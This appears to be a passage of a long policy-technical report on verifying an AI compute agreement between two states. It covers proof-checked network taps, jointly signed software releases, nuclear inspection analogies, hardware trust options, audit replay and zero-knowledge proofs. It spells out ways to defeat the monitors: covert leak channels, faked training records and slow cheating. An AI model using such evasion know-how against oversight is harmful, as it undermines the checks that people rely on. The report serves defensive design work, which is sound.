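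For a network tap, proving one theorem can address both states' fears. The theorem is that, whatever traffic comes in, the tap sends out the correct fingerprints in the correct order and nothing else. Sending the correct fingerprints in order rules out false records, and sending nothing else rules out stolen data. An auditing program also needs a property called noninterference. If two sets of secret data should get the same verdict, the program must produce exactly the same output for both, so that the output reveals only the verdict.

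The main obstacle to proving software correct used to be the labor required. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI has since greatly reduced that labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library.

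That is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the ones before it. The checker can be a small program, and A and B could each write their own. The AI that wrote the proof doesn't need to be trustworthy. Claude's proofs are about the compiled code, so they hold even if the compiler made a mistake or contained a back door.

Other projects are closer to what a monitored cluster needs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project with Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build software that serves AI models to users, with machine-checked proofs that it works correctly. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds it. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections, as it runs inside Linux. At the pace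 of the seL4 proof, this verification would take almost three person-years. The team wants to learn whether AI can do it at commercial speed.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports the most ambitious example. In five weeks, one specialist in formal methods used AI on ordinary consumer subscriptions to produce a working set of layers, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, each verified to a stated degree. The paper doesn't claim that others could repeat this. If they can, each state could build its own verification equipment from scratch instead of inspecting its rival's. Each state would still need a factory it trusted, because a proof about a chip's design does not show that the factory followed the design.

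A proof also covers only what is in its specification, the exact statement it proves. If the specification omits timing, a program can pass every check and still leak secrets by varying the length of its pauses. Specifications are much shorter than proofs, so people can read them. A's engineers should write the part that forbids false reports and B's the part that forbids leaks, since each side knows best what it fears.

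*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and concludes that it could secure a substantial share of vulnerable components but not remove all risk. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* reserves formal methods for the parts of a data center that need the highest assurance, which it keeps minimal. For A and B, those parts would be the taps, the signature checks, the programs that read file headers and the final comparison.

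Proof is impractical for some jobs in the auditing room. Cankaya expects AI agents to help judge whether an approved model did banned work, such as running a covert influence campaign. No one can write a theorem that defines such a campaign, and B could hide text in its records that misleads the agents. A can partly make up for this by running newer software on old records, since B cannot know what a future agent will detect.

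### Who approves a release, and how fast

Each new version of the software gives either side a chance to add something, so A and B could send every release through the same steps.

1. Engineers publish the source code and the specification.
2. Each state compiles the program at home, and the two compare hashes.
3. Each state runs its own proof checker.
4. Each state signs the hash with a key that it keeps in its own country.
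5. A device installs the program only if both signatures are valid and the version number is higher than that of the installed program.

The last step stops anyone from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. Cankaya considers a check for two signatures simple enough for a small trusted device, even if the signed program is complex. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a similar rule for monitoring hardware. A device would accept an update only if enough stakeholders from an agreed list approved it, and different types of update could require different stakeholders. An update could also change the rules for later updates. A and B should treat that kind of update as an amendment to the agreement, because a state that approves one carelessly could lose its veto.

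If a release requires both states' keys, either state can block it. Adding a third party and accepting any two of the three keys would prevent this, but the third party and A could then install code in B's buildings against B's wishes. B is unlikely to accept that for software that reads its secrets.

Urgent repairs are harder to handle under this arrangement. If B finds a serious flaw and A takes two months to review the patch, someone may exploit the flaw in the meantime. If A has to approve the patch overnight, B has a good opportunity to hide a back door in it. The two states could set the review time by what the patch does. A patch that only switches off a faulty feature is easy to check, so they could approve it within a day, while a patch that adds code would go through the full process.

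Cankaya separates recording from evaluation, which makes delays much less dangerous. The auditing room can shut down while the taps keep recording, and the repaired software can later check samples from the days it was closed. B would have to store more data. A tapped link that carries an average of 10 gigabits per second produces about 108 terabytes a day, or 1.5 petabytes in two weeks, which the owner of a large cluster can afford to store. The agreement could limit how many days a year the room may stay closed, so that neither side can avoid checks by declaring one emergency after another.

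A flaw in a tap is a bigger problem, because fixed circuits can't be patched and the device has to be replaced. Both states would need a stock of spares they had already examined, and B's records from the faulty period should get extra checks.

### How nuclear inspectors faced the same problem

Researchers in nuclear arms control have worked for decades on instruments that rival states could both trust. States had an older dispute over access to each other's territory. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a full nuclear test ban in early 1963 could be summed up by the number of yearly inspections on each other's soil. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

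Measuring a warhead raises the same two fears as monitoring a cluster. Suppose a host country promises to dismantle 100 warheads and presents them in sealed containers. The inspectors want evidence that each container holds a real warhead. A detailed radiation measurement would provide it, but would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The inspectors therefore need to know that the instrument gives true results, which specialists call authentication, and the host needs to know that it reveals no secrets, which they call certification.

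Their solution was the information barrier, a sealed system that takes the sensitive measurement, analyzes it and shows only a yes-or-no result, such as a green or red light. A hundred results reveal at most 100 bits. If hidden code could choose among 16 delays before the light came on, each result would carry four more bits, so the host has to control the timing as well.

CIVET, one of the systems Cankaya describes, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and released only a pass or fail result. TRIS used custom hardware for one operation, comparing compressed radiation measurements in an isolated environment. Both systems gave up flexibility to make inspection easier.

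Some researchers went further and used old processors. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, an 8-bit chip from 1975 that also ran the Apple II. Nobody who made the chip in the 1970s had a reason to add a back door for a warhead inspection decades later. The chip also has only a few thousand transistors, so a laboratory can photograph and trace all of them. The remaining worry is that someone might sell a modern imitation as an old chip.

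Random selection helps with newer equipment. The two sides can build 20 identical instruments and let the inspectors choose one for the measurement and several others to take home and dismantle. If one of the 20 has a back door, the chance that the inspectors measure with it is 5 percent. If most of them have one, dismantling several gives the inspectors a good chance of finding a back door, provided it is visible. The host keeps the instrument that took the measurement, because it may have stored secrets. For the same reason, B could not let A take home a tap that had read B's traffic.

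According to Cankaya, researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple custom chips. This record is discouraging for anyone who wants a complex chip that both sides trust. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

AI monitoring also needs more capable equipment than warhead monitoring. An instrument for warheads can take minutes over one measurement and repeat the same task for years, while a single fast network link in a data center may carry 400 gigabits per second. The original 6502 chip can execute at most about 500,000 instructions per second, so about 100,000 bytes would arrive in the time it takes to execute one instruction. Old chips could still compare two fingerprints or hold back a report, but they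 could not fingerprint the traffic or rerun a model.

### Three ways to trust the hardware

One option is to build a new chip that both states trust. In Petrie and Aarne's proposal, FlexHEG, a guarantee processor with an open design monitors an AI chip and checks that it follows agreed rules, while a secure enclosure around both chips shows whether anyone has tampered. In the strongest version, the processor sits directly in the path of the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so it does not have to rely on the AI chip's reports about itself.

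FlexHEG's great advantage is that it can prevent violations as well as detect them. The guarantee processor could refuse to run a forbidden job, and the enclosure could permanently disable the AI chip if someone tried to break in. A state could then make credible promises about what its chips will do. If an agreement relies on detection alone, states have to hope that the threat of punishment is enough to deter violations.

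One objection to it is the time required. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the paper appeared, the full change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between late 2028 and early 2033. Fitting the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily. The nuclear experience raises a more serious objection, which is that an open design lets A and B study the plans, but they still have no accepted way to show that the factory followed them.

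Attestation by commercial chips is the quickest option to adopt because it needs little equipment beyond the chips that companies already buy. Petrie and Aarne note that changes to firmware and software are the fastest to deploy. Firmware could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new license, which a regulator would issue only after seeing evidence of compliance. But auditors struggle to check firmware on a proprietary chip, and commercial confidential computing is weak against anyone with physical access to the hardware. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust chip companies to resist foreign governments, let alone the companies' own governments. If A's companies make most of the chips, attestation also gives A much more reassurance than it gives B.

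The two approaches can conflict. Petrie and Aarne found that a separate monitoring device could read an Nvidia chip's memory directly, but that the confidential computing available at the time blocked this access.

In Cankaya's draft, each state uses its own devices and the system compares their results, so the two states don't need a processor they both trust. When state A's tap sends out a fingerprint of the traffic as a pulse of light, a glass splitter gives state B an identical copy, and B recomputes the fingerprint from its own record of the traffic. If the tap has replaced a fingerprint with stolen data, the two won't match. The light might still carry secrets in its timing or color, so B's equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it on as new light, in batches or at random times. A second splitter returns a copy to A's device, which checks that B has changed nothing.

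The auditing room works in a similar way. It contains at least three small computer systems, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and a report leaves only if all three produce the same result. A false report of compliance could therefore leave only if A's system produced the same false result, and a report containing stolen data could leave only if B's system produced the same extra bits. Both states have to inspect and trust only simple parts such as the splitters, in which two glass fibers touch, and an engineer can examine those under a microscope.

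| | Chips both sides trust (FlexHEG) | Attestation by commercial chips | Cross-checked devices (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each state must trust | The design, the factory and the enclosure | The chip maker and its government | Its own devices and simple optical parts |
| Time to deploy | Years | Partly available now | Weeks or months, as a goal |
| Can it block forbidden work? | Yes | Possibly, with licenses | No, it only detects it |
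| Main weakness | Nobody can prove a chip has no back door | Physical access and pressure on the maker | Shared flaws, disputes and the need for guards |

Cross-checking requires systems that differ, since a flaw in a shared part or code library could defeat them all together. It also requires each state to make at least simple processors at home, which few countries can do. Even a network tap contains a fairly sophisticated chip that turns light into bits, and Cankaya concedes that securing the supply of such chips for one country takes years and expensive infrastructure. That timeline is hard to reconcile with the goal of installing the system within months.

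Disagreements between the systems can also leak secrets. A's system can send A one bit by deliberately producing a wrong result, because A sees whether a report comes out. If the states tolerate one unexplained fault a week, a 256-bit key would take about five years to leak. But if the room releases 1,000 results a week one at a time, A's system can send about ten bits by choosing which one to spoil, and the key would leak in six months. Releasing results in weekly batches would bring the rate back close to one bit a week.

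No one has built the whole system. Aircraft and spacecraft have long compared the outputs of redundant computers, but mainly to catch accidental faults. SAFER PATH, a research design that Cankaya cites, is meant to guard against deliberately altered chips by running programs on several different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical ones. It is still an open question how to install the devices, power them and raise an alarm when their outputs differ.

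Cross-checking is still the most promising choice for an agreement that has to begin within a few years. It has many unsolved engineering problems, but FlexHEG requires both states to trust a factory, and attestation requires them to trust a company that one of their governments can command. The states can also combine the methods. Attestation would give a cheater one more check to defeat, even if neither state would rely on it alone, and FlexHEG could add enforcement later if researchers find a way to examine complex chips.

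### Replacing the cryptography

Every method described so far depends on cryptography, which can fail years after the two states have chosen it. If B could find two records with the same hash, it could commit to one and later show A the other. If someone broke the signature method, they could forge software releases. Events in late 2026 gave A and B good reason to prepare for such failures.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption and digital signature. One bypasses older signature protections, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). A state that chooses old chips because they are easy to inspect should therefore replace the old cryptography that came with them.

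On November 30, Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its internal models, on some forms of lattice cryptography, the basis of leading methods meant to resist quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve, but still advised organizations to continue moving to the new methods. ML-DSA is a signature standard, so A and B might well have chosen it to sign their releases.

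*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that American officials urged a faster switch the same week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Unpublished discoveries complicate a treaty because A may know of a weakness that B doesn't, and A's intelligence service would rather exploit it than reveal it. The agreement should let either state demand that the cryptography be replaced without giving a reason.

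A device that accepts releases under only one signature method has no safe way to install a replacement once that method fails, because an attacker could forge the replacement too. Designers can avoid this by requiring two signatures from each state from the start, each using a method based on different mathematics. An attacker would then have to break both methods to forge a release, and the states could replace one while the other still worked.

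Network taps are harder to update because their hash function is built into the fixed circuits that protect them from attack. Each tap could hash the same traffic with two unrelated functions from the start, such as SHA-2 and SHA-3. This would double the number of fingerprints, but if one function failed, old records could still be reliably checked against the other's fingerprints while engineers replaced the taps.

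If the taps compute only one hash, B has to recommit its stored records under a new hash function before the old one fails. The auditing room can check a sample to confirm that the old and new hashes come from the same data. After the old function fails, a match proves much less, because B could have altered the record before rehashing it.

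## Running audits without leaking the weights

A commitment stops state B from changing a record, but the record may still be false. To test it, someone has to rerun the computation, which requires the weights. State A wants the test and is also the most likely thief, so B has to assume that A designed its audit equipment to steal the weights.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines an early way to audit training runs without revealing the weights. The developer saves its code, its training data in order and periodic snapshots of the weights, but gives the verifier only hashes of them. A trusted cluster then checks the saved material against the hashes and the rules, and the verifier learns only whether the run complied. This requires a cluster that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart called finding one "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid needing one by having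 each state's devices check the other's.

Cankaya also sets a standard for such a system, which is that monitoring should leave the site no less secure than it was before. Taken literally, this allows no added risk. If thieves have a 5 percent chance of stealing B's weights each year, and an auditing room adds a separate 1 percent chance, the total rises to 5.95 percent, and B has to tighten security elsewhere to make up for it. If B has ten data centers, each with its own auditing room and the same 1 percent added risk, the chance that at least one room leaks in a year is 9.6 percent. A single shared room would reduce that risk, but B would then have to move its secrets out of the buildings that protect them.

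### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a customer in B sends a contract to an approved model and asks for a summary. The network tap fingerprints the request and the answer, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic. It cuts the traffic into slices without identifying where one file ends and the next begins. B doesn't have to trust the tap, because B recomputes every fingerprint that leaves. A could hide data in the last digits of timestamps, so the tap sends none. Instead, each state records when a fingerprint arrives. A still learns how many arrive each minute, which shows roughly how busy the cluster is.

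B keeps the readable traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which fingerprints belong to which file. B can give A a version with only broad labels, such as "answer to a request" or "file download". A doesn't have to trust the labels, because they are checked in the auditing room. Without labels, A would have to ask for long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete file, so more of B's data would enter the room. But labels also show A where the interesting files are, which is a good reason to leave the choice of what to audit to a random draw.

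Weeks later, the draw picks the contract summary. A's request enters the room through a one-way link, which has its only laser at A's end and its only sensor at the room's end. B watches the link for any light travelling out of the room.

B then loads the matching traffic, the full manifest entries and the model's weights into the room. This is the riskiest step for B, because computers that A supplied can now read B's weights. B relies on the air gap, on shielding against radio and power-line signals, and on guards who search everyone who leaves. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar division of control, in which the verifier supplies and runs the chips while the prover controls every way out. The room may need only three racks of equipment, so B can take precautions that would be impractical for a whole data center. Any drive that has held the weights has to stay in the room, and B should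 destroy it there when it fails. A relies on the fingerprints it has held for weeks, and B fails the check if its traffic doesn't match them.

Next, the room's three computer systems, each trusted by a different party, rerun the request. Getting exactly the same answer from all three is hard because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small units, and the order of addition depends on how the owner has arranged the work.

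Cankaya asks B to record five things so that another computer can repeat the additions in the original order:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how B divided the model among its chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, or how many requests the chips handled together

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and it is a single number. Cankaya has shown this works for a model with 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimized for speed. If A accepted answers that were close but not exact, B could hide data in the small differences.

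Each system compares its result with the recorded answer and checks whether the rules allowed the work. Checking whether the model is on the approved list is simple, but AI agents may have to decide whether the summary was part of a fraud. Agentic Witnessing, a research design that Cankaya cites, lets such an agent answer only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer reveals at most two bits, however much private text the agent has read.

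Once all three systems agree, the room releases a report. If the summary passes, the report can consist of the fingerprints A asked about, which A already has. If it fails, the report also identifies the fingerprints of the suspicious data. Fixing the report's length and release time makes it hard to add hidden information.

A could still steal information by proposing a screening program that returns "compliant" only when one chosen bit of the weights is 1. All three systems would run the program correctly and return the same verdict, and A would learn that bit. At 10,000 audits a day, A could collect nearly half a megabyte in a year. That is far too little to hold the weights, but it could be enough to describe a secret training method. B's engineers would have to read and sign every screening program before it entered the room.

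### How many checks are enough

A and B can afford to rerun only a small sample. If A checks each computation with probability s, and B commits k violations, the chance that A checks at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>

because (1 − s)<sup>k</sup> is the chance that all of them escape.

| Violations | 1 in 100 checked | 1 in 1,000 checked | 1 in 10,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
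| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

In the earlier example of deterrence, B would cheat only if its chance of being caught was below 25 percent. If A checks one computation in 1,000, the chance of catching B reaches 25 percent once B has committed 288 violations. Few banned projects are that small, since a covert training run or influence campaign would involve many thousands of separate computations.

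If n random checks find no violations, A can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than about 3/n of the work. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so after 10,000 clean checks it is about 0.03 percent for a small cluster or a huge one. But a small share of a huge cluster's work can still be a lot. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, and 0.03 percent of those is about 5 million.

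The arithmetic assumes that a check always recognizes a violation. That is reasonable if B ran a different model, because the rerun won't match, but less reasonable if B put an approved model to a banned use. If the screening agents notice only one such case in five, checking one computation in 1,000 is no better than a perfect check of one in 5,000. A would then have only a 45 percent chance of catching at least one of 3,000 violations.

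The records should be cut into pieces that each represent about the same amount of computing. Otherwise, a job that occupies 5 percent of the cluster for a month but is recorded as one item has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked. Cankaya prefers pieces as small as a single forward pass, in which data go through the model once.

### Rerunning the work on A's machines

Replay on hardware that the verifier trusts gives the verifier the strongest evidence, because it knows exactly which program ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses this approach, sending the readable data to a secure cluster that the verifier trusts, without showing the data to the verifier directly.

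Even if A has the program, A may struggle to tell whether the program trains a model or only runs one. No general procedure can classify every possible program correctly, and B could disguise its code. A and B can avoid the problem by keeping a list of approved inference programs alongside the list of approved models.

A may also lack B's type of chip. If A reruns the work on B's chips, a back door hidden in the chips could make them pass the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that B convert its code to run on A's hardware, and that A calculate independently how B's chips should perform. A could also simulate B's chips in detail, but an expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. If the auditing room has 1 percent of the cluster's computing power and replay takes ten times as much computation as the original work, A can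 check one computation in 1,000. With full simulation, A can check one in a million, and B could commit 3 million violations before its chance of being caught reached 95 percent. Detailed simulation is therefore more useful for testing the faster methods on a few examples.

B could also fake a training run by hiding finished weights inside its "training data" and writing code that unpacks them. A replay would then reproduce B's record perfectly, although the training never took place. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover supply only the parts of a training step, each kept separate from the others, and that the verifier supply the program that connects them. The verifier can also replace the prover's calculation of how to adjust the weights with one it knows to be correct. These restrictions make it much harder to smuggle in finished weights, but nobody has shown that they stop every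 such trick.

### Rerunning the work on B's machines

B would much rather rerun the work on its own machines, so that its secrets never reach A's equipment. But A can't trust what happens inside those machines. It can only check what it can measure from outside, such as how much data went in, how much came out and how much computing power was available in between.

Reuter and colleagues argue in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) that auditors can rule out large training runs by checking that a data center's work divides into small, separate computations. The audited party first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. Each later output must be reproducible from those weights and code and a small input, using a limited amount of computing. Ordinary inference passes easily, because even a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes.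 Training a trillion-weight model fails, because each step depends on 10 terabytes or more of results from earlier steps. The team argues that a frontier training run would fail the check even if it used methods designed to evade it.

This approach suits a ban on large training runs, but it can't show whether B used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because A never sees the content of the work. A also has to know how powerful the replay machines are, and both states have to accept the devices that compare the hashes. If those devices failed or gave false results, B could claim a match for anything.

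### Proving the result without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. B could prove that a model on the approved list turned a particular fingerprinted input into a particular output, and A could check the proof at home on its own computer, without any device it controls reading B's weights. Standard systems reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, although researchers have hidden this for one simpler type of model.

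The main obstacle is the computing time needed to make the proofs. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. The same chip can run an ordinary pass of that size in less than a second. Cankaya points out that B would need to prove only a random sample. At zkLLM's speed, 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and a day without failures would rule out a forbidden share above 0.028 percent. A model 100 times larger would need 1,000 chips for the same result, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has so far.

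In July 2026, an outside reviewer of the AI Futures Project's Plan A measured a much larger slowdown. On tiny models, proving that a model had produced a token took over a million times as long as running the model. Tiny models probably exaggerate the slowdown, because every proof has some fixed overhead. The reviewer also proved the chip's exact rounded arithmetic, whereas zkLLM proves a whole-number approximation of it. The reviewer still thought proofs could be practical. With 0.1 percent of a data center's computing power, B could prove one token in every billion, and would probably be caught after producing about a billion false ones. At a few bytes per token, B could have smuggled out only a few gigabytes by then.

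The discussion that followed corrected this estimate. Each step also produces intermediate results, called keys and values, that the model reuses for later tokens. In a very large model these take up about 30 kilobytes per step, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes. That is enough for 15 full exchanges of updates when training a trillion-weight model, or two and a half minutes of ordinary training. It would last much longer if B compressed the updates and exchanged them less often.

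Specialists also warned that a proof might have to cover every earlier token in a conversation, which would multiply the computation by another 10,000 for a long conversation. The reviewer replied that B could commit to the stored keys and values and prove only one step. This seems right, since A can sample the earlier steps too. A more lasting concern is that programs for making proofs have contained errors that let people "prove" false statements without anyone noticing.

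*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation but gives less certainty. The prover commits to every intermediate result of a computation, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. A prover that faked the output would be caught if any of these paths crossed an inconsistency, and that risk may be enough to deter a covert adversary. The check exposes some intermediate results, so B would probably want to run it inside the auditing room.

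Training is harder to prove than inference because a run contains millions of linked steps. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes committing to the training plan, data and starting weights in advance, and hashing selected intermediate results during the run. When A challenges a step, B reruns it privately and proves that randomly chosen parts match the earlier hashes. The team expects this to add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, not counting the cost of making the proofs, mostly because the chips must round numbers the same way every time. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

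The team thinks a working version is about 36 months away, but has not built or measured the whole system. It covers only models that use all their weights for every token, while some leading models use only a fraction of them. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and training across several data centers. It still needs network taps because, without them, B could commit to a consistent record of a run that never happened.

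| | Replay on A's machines | Replay on B's machines | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can A's equipment read the weights? | Yes, inside the room | No | No |
| What A can check | The model, the code and how B used them | Limits on data and computing | Any rule that engineers can state exactly |
| Main cost | A heavily guarded room | Devices and limits that both sides accept | Computing for each proof |
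| Main danger | Theft through the room | Violations too small for the limits to exclude | Errors in the proof program |

An agreement that only bans large training runs could rely on B's machines and spare B much of the risk of theft. If the agreement also restricts what approved models may do, A needs to examine their outputs, and the auditing room is the most practical option for now. Cankaya thinks proofs could replace the room once they require little enough computation. Until then, the prospect of a later proof could discourage B from faking records.

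### When a check fails

A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. Cankaya separates three cases. If B can't produce a record, or the record doesn't match its fingerprint, B has failed outright. If the record matches but the rerun gives a different answer, B may have lied about the work, given the wrong settings or suffered a technical fault. If the three systems in the room give different answers from one another, that discrepancy needs to be investigated.

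Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. If one honest computation in 100,000 fails because of a fault, 10,000 checks a day will produce a false alarm about every ten days. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. But excusing every mismatch would be just as harmful, because at one check per 1,000 computations, each extra mismatch that A overlooks corresponds to about 1,000 violations.

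The two states need to learn the normal error rate before the agreement takes effect. If an honest cluster averages three mismatches a month, ten or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 900. A could treat such a month as grounds for a full investigation, but B could stay below that threshold by cheating slowly. Reducing faults would let A lower the threshold and detect slower cheating without running more checks.

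Repeating the replay will reveal many temporary faults in the auditing room, but not a fault that hit B's chip during the original work, because the record itself will be wrong. Nearby records can help identify such a fault, since a failing chip tends to spoil other work too. To trace a software disagreement, the states could adapt a protocol from Anchuri and colleagues in which two competing computers identify the correct result in a small number of rounds. If the computers compare their work at the halfway point and keep halving the part in dispute, they can find the first differing step among a billion in about 30 rounds, and engineers then have to examine only that step.

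Cankaya calls for a procedure of gradually increasing disclosure that ends by attributing the failure to error or malice, but leaves its details open. A and B could agree on steps like these:

1. Within a day, all three systems repeat the replay from the same record. The room reports only whether the mismatch remains.
2. Within three days, the room checks other work from the same chips and hours. It reports the number of mismatches.
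3. Within a week, the systems find the first step where they differ. The room reports the type of operation but none of the values.
4. Within two weeks, B gives an explanation, and engineers from both states test it inside the room. They may inspect the chip that did the work.
5. Within a month, a panel acceptable to both states examines the readable record inside the room and decides whether the cause was an error or a violation. If B refuses to cooperate at any step, the check counts as failed.

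The procedure also has to protect B, because A could cause false mismatches to trigger the later steps. If the investigation traces a fault to A's system, A should have to replace that system, and a repeated fault should count against A. A yearly limit on the last two steps would also reduce what A could learn, but B might use up the limit with harmless faults and then start cheating. The panel could lift the limit whenever mismatches rose well above the normal rate.

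Some violations will cause harm before the month is over. If the disputed work might belong to a secret training run, the agreement could require B to switch off the chips involved while the investigation continues. An honest B would lose some computing time, and A could compensate B if a fault in A's equipment had caused the dispute.

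## Retrofitting an existing cluster

When an agreement takes effect, nearly all the chips it covers will already be running in buildings not designed for inspection. Petrie and Aarne estimated that monitoring hardware built into new chips would take years to spread, and governments may not have that long. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A retrofit, which adds monitoring and security to an existing cluster, is the quickest way for states A and B to put physical monitoring in place.

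Cankaya's working draft for MIRI sets targets for such a retrofit. Installation should take weeks or months, using parts that suppliers can already make in quantity. The equipment should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For Colossus 1, a data center that cost the AI company xAI about $9.3 billion, those limits come to roughly $930 million and $93 million.

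### Inventory and inspection

B must first give A a list of what is in its building, including every chip, disk and cable. A's inspectors then compare the list with what they find. An undeclared disk could preserve data that B was supposed to erase, and an undeclared cable could carry data around the monitors. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes several depths of inspection.

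| Inspection | What it can find | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Looking and measuring from outside | Extra cables, leaking enclosures | Very little, so inspectors can cover most of the cluster |
| Opening a server | Undeclared disks or radio parts | Downtime |
| X-raying parts | Differences from a known good part | Downtime |
| Taking hardware apart in a laboratory | Devices hidden deep inside ordinary parts | The hardware itself |

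Electronics buyers already use X-rays to detect counterfeit parts. Dismantling whole racks is an expensive and unreliable way to find rare alterations. A rack of leading chips costs about $4 million, so destroying ten would cost about $40 million. If B had altered one rack in ten, ten racks chosen at random would have a 65 percent chance of including an altered one, but if B had altered one in a hundred, the chance would be under 10 percent. Inspectors would do better to dismantle cheap parts where alterations could easily be hidden. If B had altered 1 percent of the power supplies, for example, dismantling 300 at random would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered unit.

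Even if an altered part is picked, the laboratory may not recognize it. MIRI offers only an intuition that a capable intelligence service would know where to look. The rest of the retrofit therefore controls what goes in and out of B's chips, in case they have been altered.

### The perimeter and its guards

Monitors on the cables are useless if B can bypass them with a spare cable. Cankaya calls for constant monitoring of the outer perimeter, the wiring of the monitors, any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. A's sensors would send A only an alarm. Inspectors would randomly check the sensors, optical parts and seals. Seals alone are unlikely to stop a state, so cameras or guards have to watch the equipment throughout its use.

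Keeping 20 guards on duty around the clock takes about 100 employees. At $150,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, or 0.16 percent of the price of Colossus 1. The published cost estimates for taps and shielding do not include guards.

The two states also have to decide how much hardware to put inside each monitored perimeter. A single perimeter around the building needs the fewest monitors, but lets B's chips exchange any data inside it. Smaller perimeters can surround pods, groups of a few hundred chips that work closely together. One pod can run a leading model, although companies often use one pod to process a request and another to generate the answer, so a perimeter might hold two. Training a leading model usually takes many pods that exchange data constantly. Small perimeters therefore suit a cluster that is only allowed to run models, while one that is also allowed to train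 them needs larger perimeters or monitors on much faster links.

### Taps on the outside links

The links between a data center and the outside world are the easiest to tap, because they carry surprisingly little data. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of a unit of 256 Nvidia chips that produces 385,000 tokens a second. With labels and formatting, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out 0.77 gigabits per second. A data center with 200,000 such chips would send about 600 gigabits per second.

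Real traffic also includes file transfers and maintenance, so the cost estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic. Handling the resulting 60 terabits per second would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the price of Colossus 1.

This figure covers only parts. B also has to store the traffic behind the fingerprints, and 600 gigabits per second comes to 6.5 petabytes a day. At $20 per terabyte, disks for a year of records would cost about $47 million, over 50 times the price of the taps. B could store much less by keeping only the answers and regenerating the repetitive packaging around them, if it could reproduce every byte.

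Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly because regulators require the evidence. Traders have reasons to hide their behavior, but unlike a state, they can't alter the equipment. An ordinary tap also doesn't stop anyone from hiding messages in the traffic it copies.

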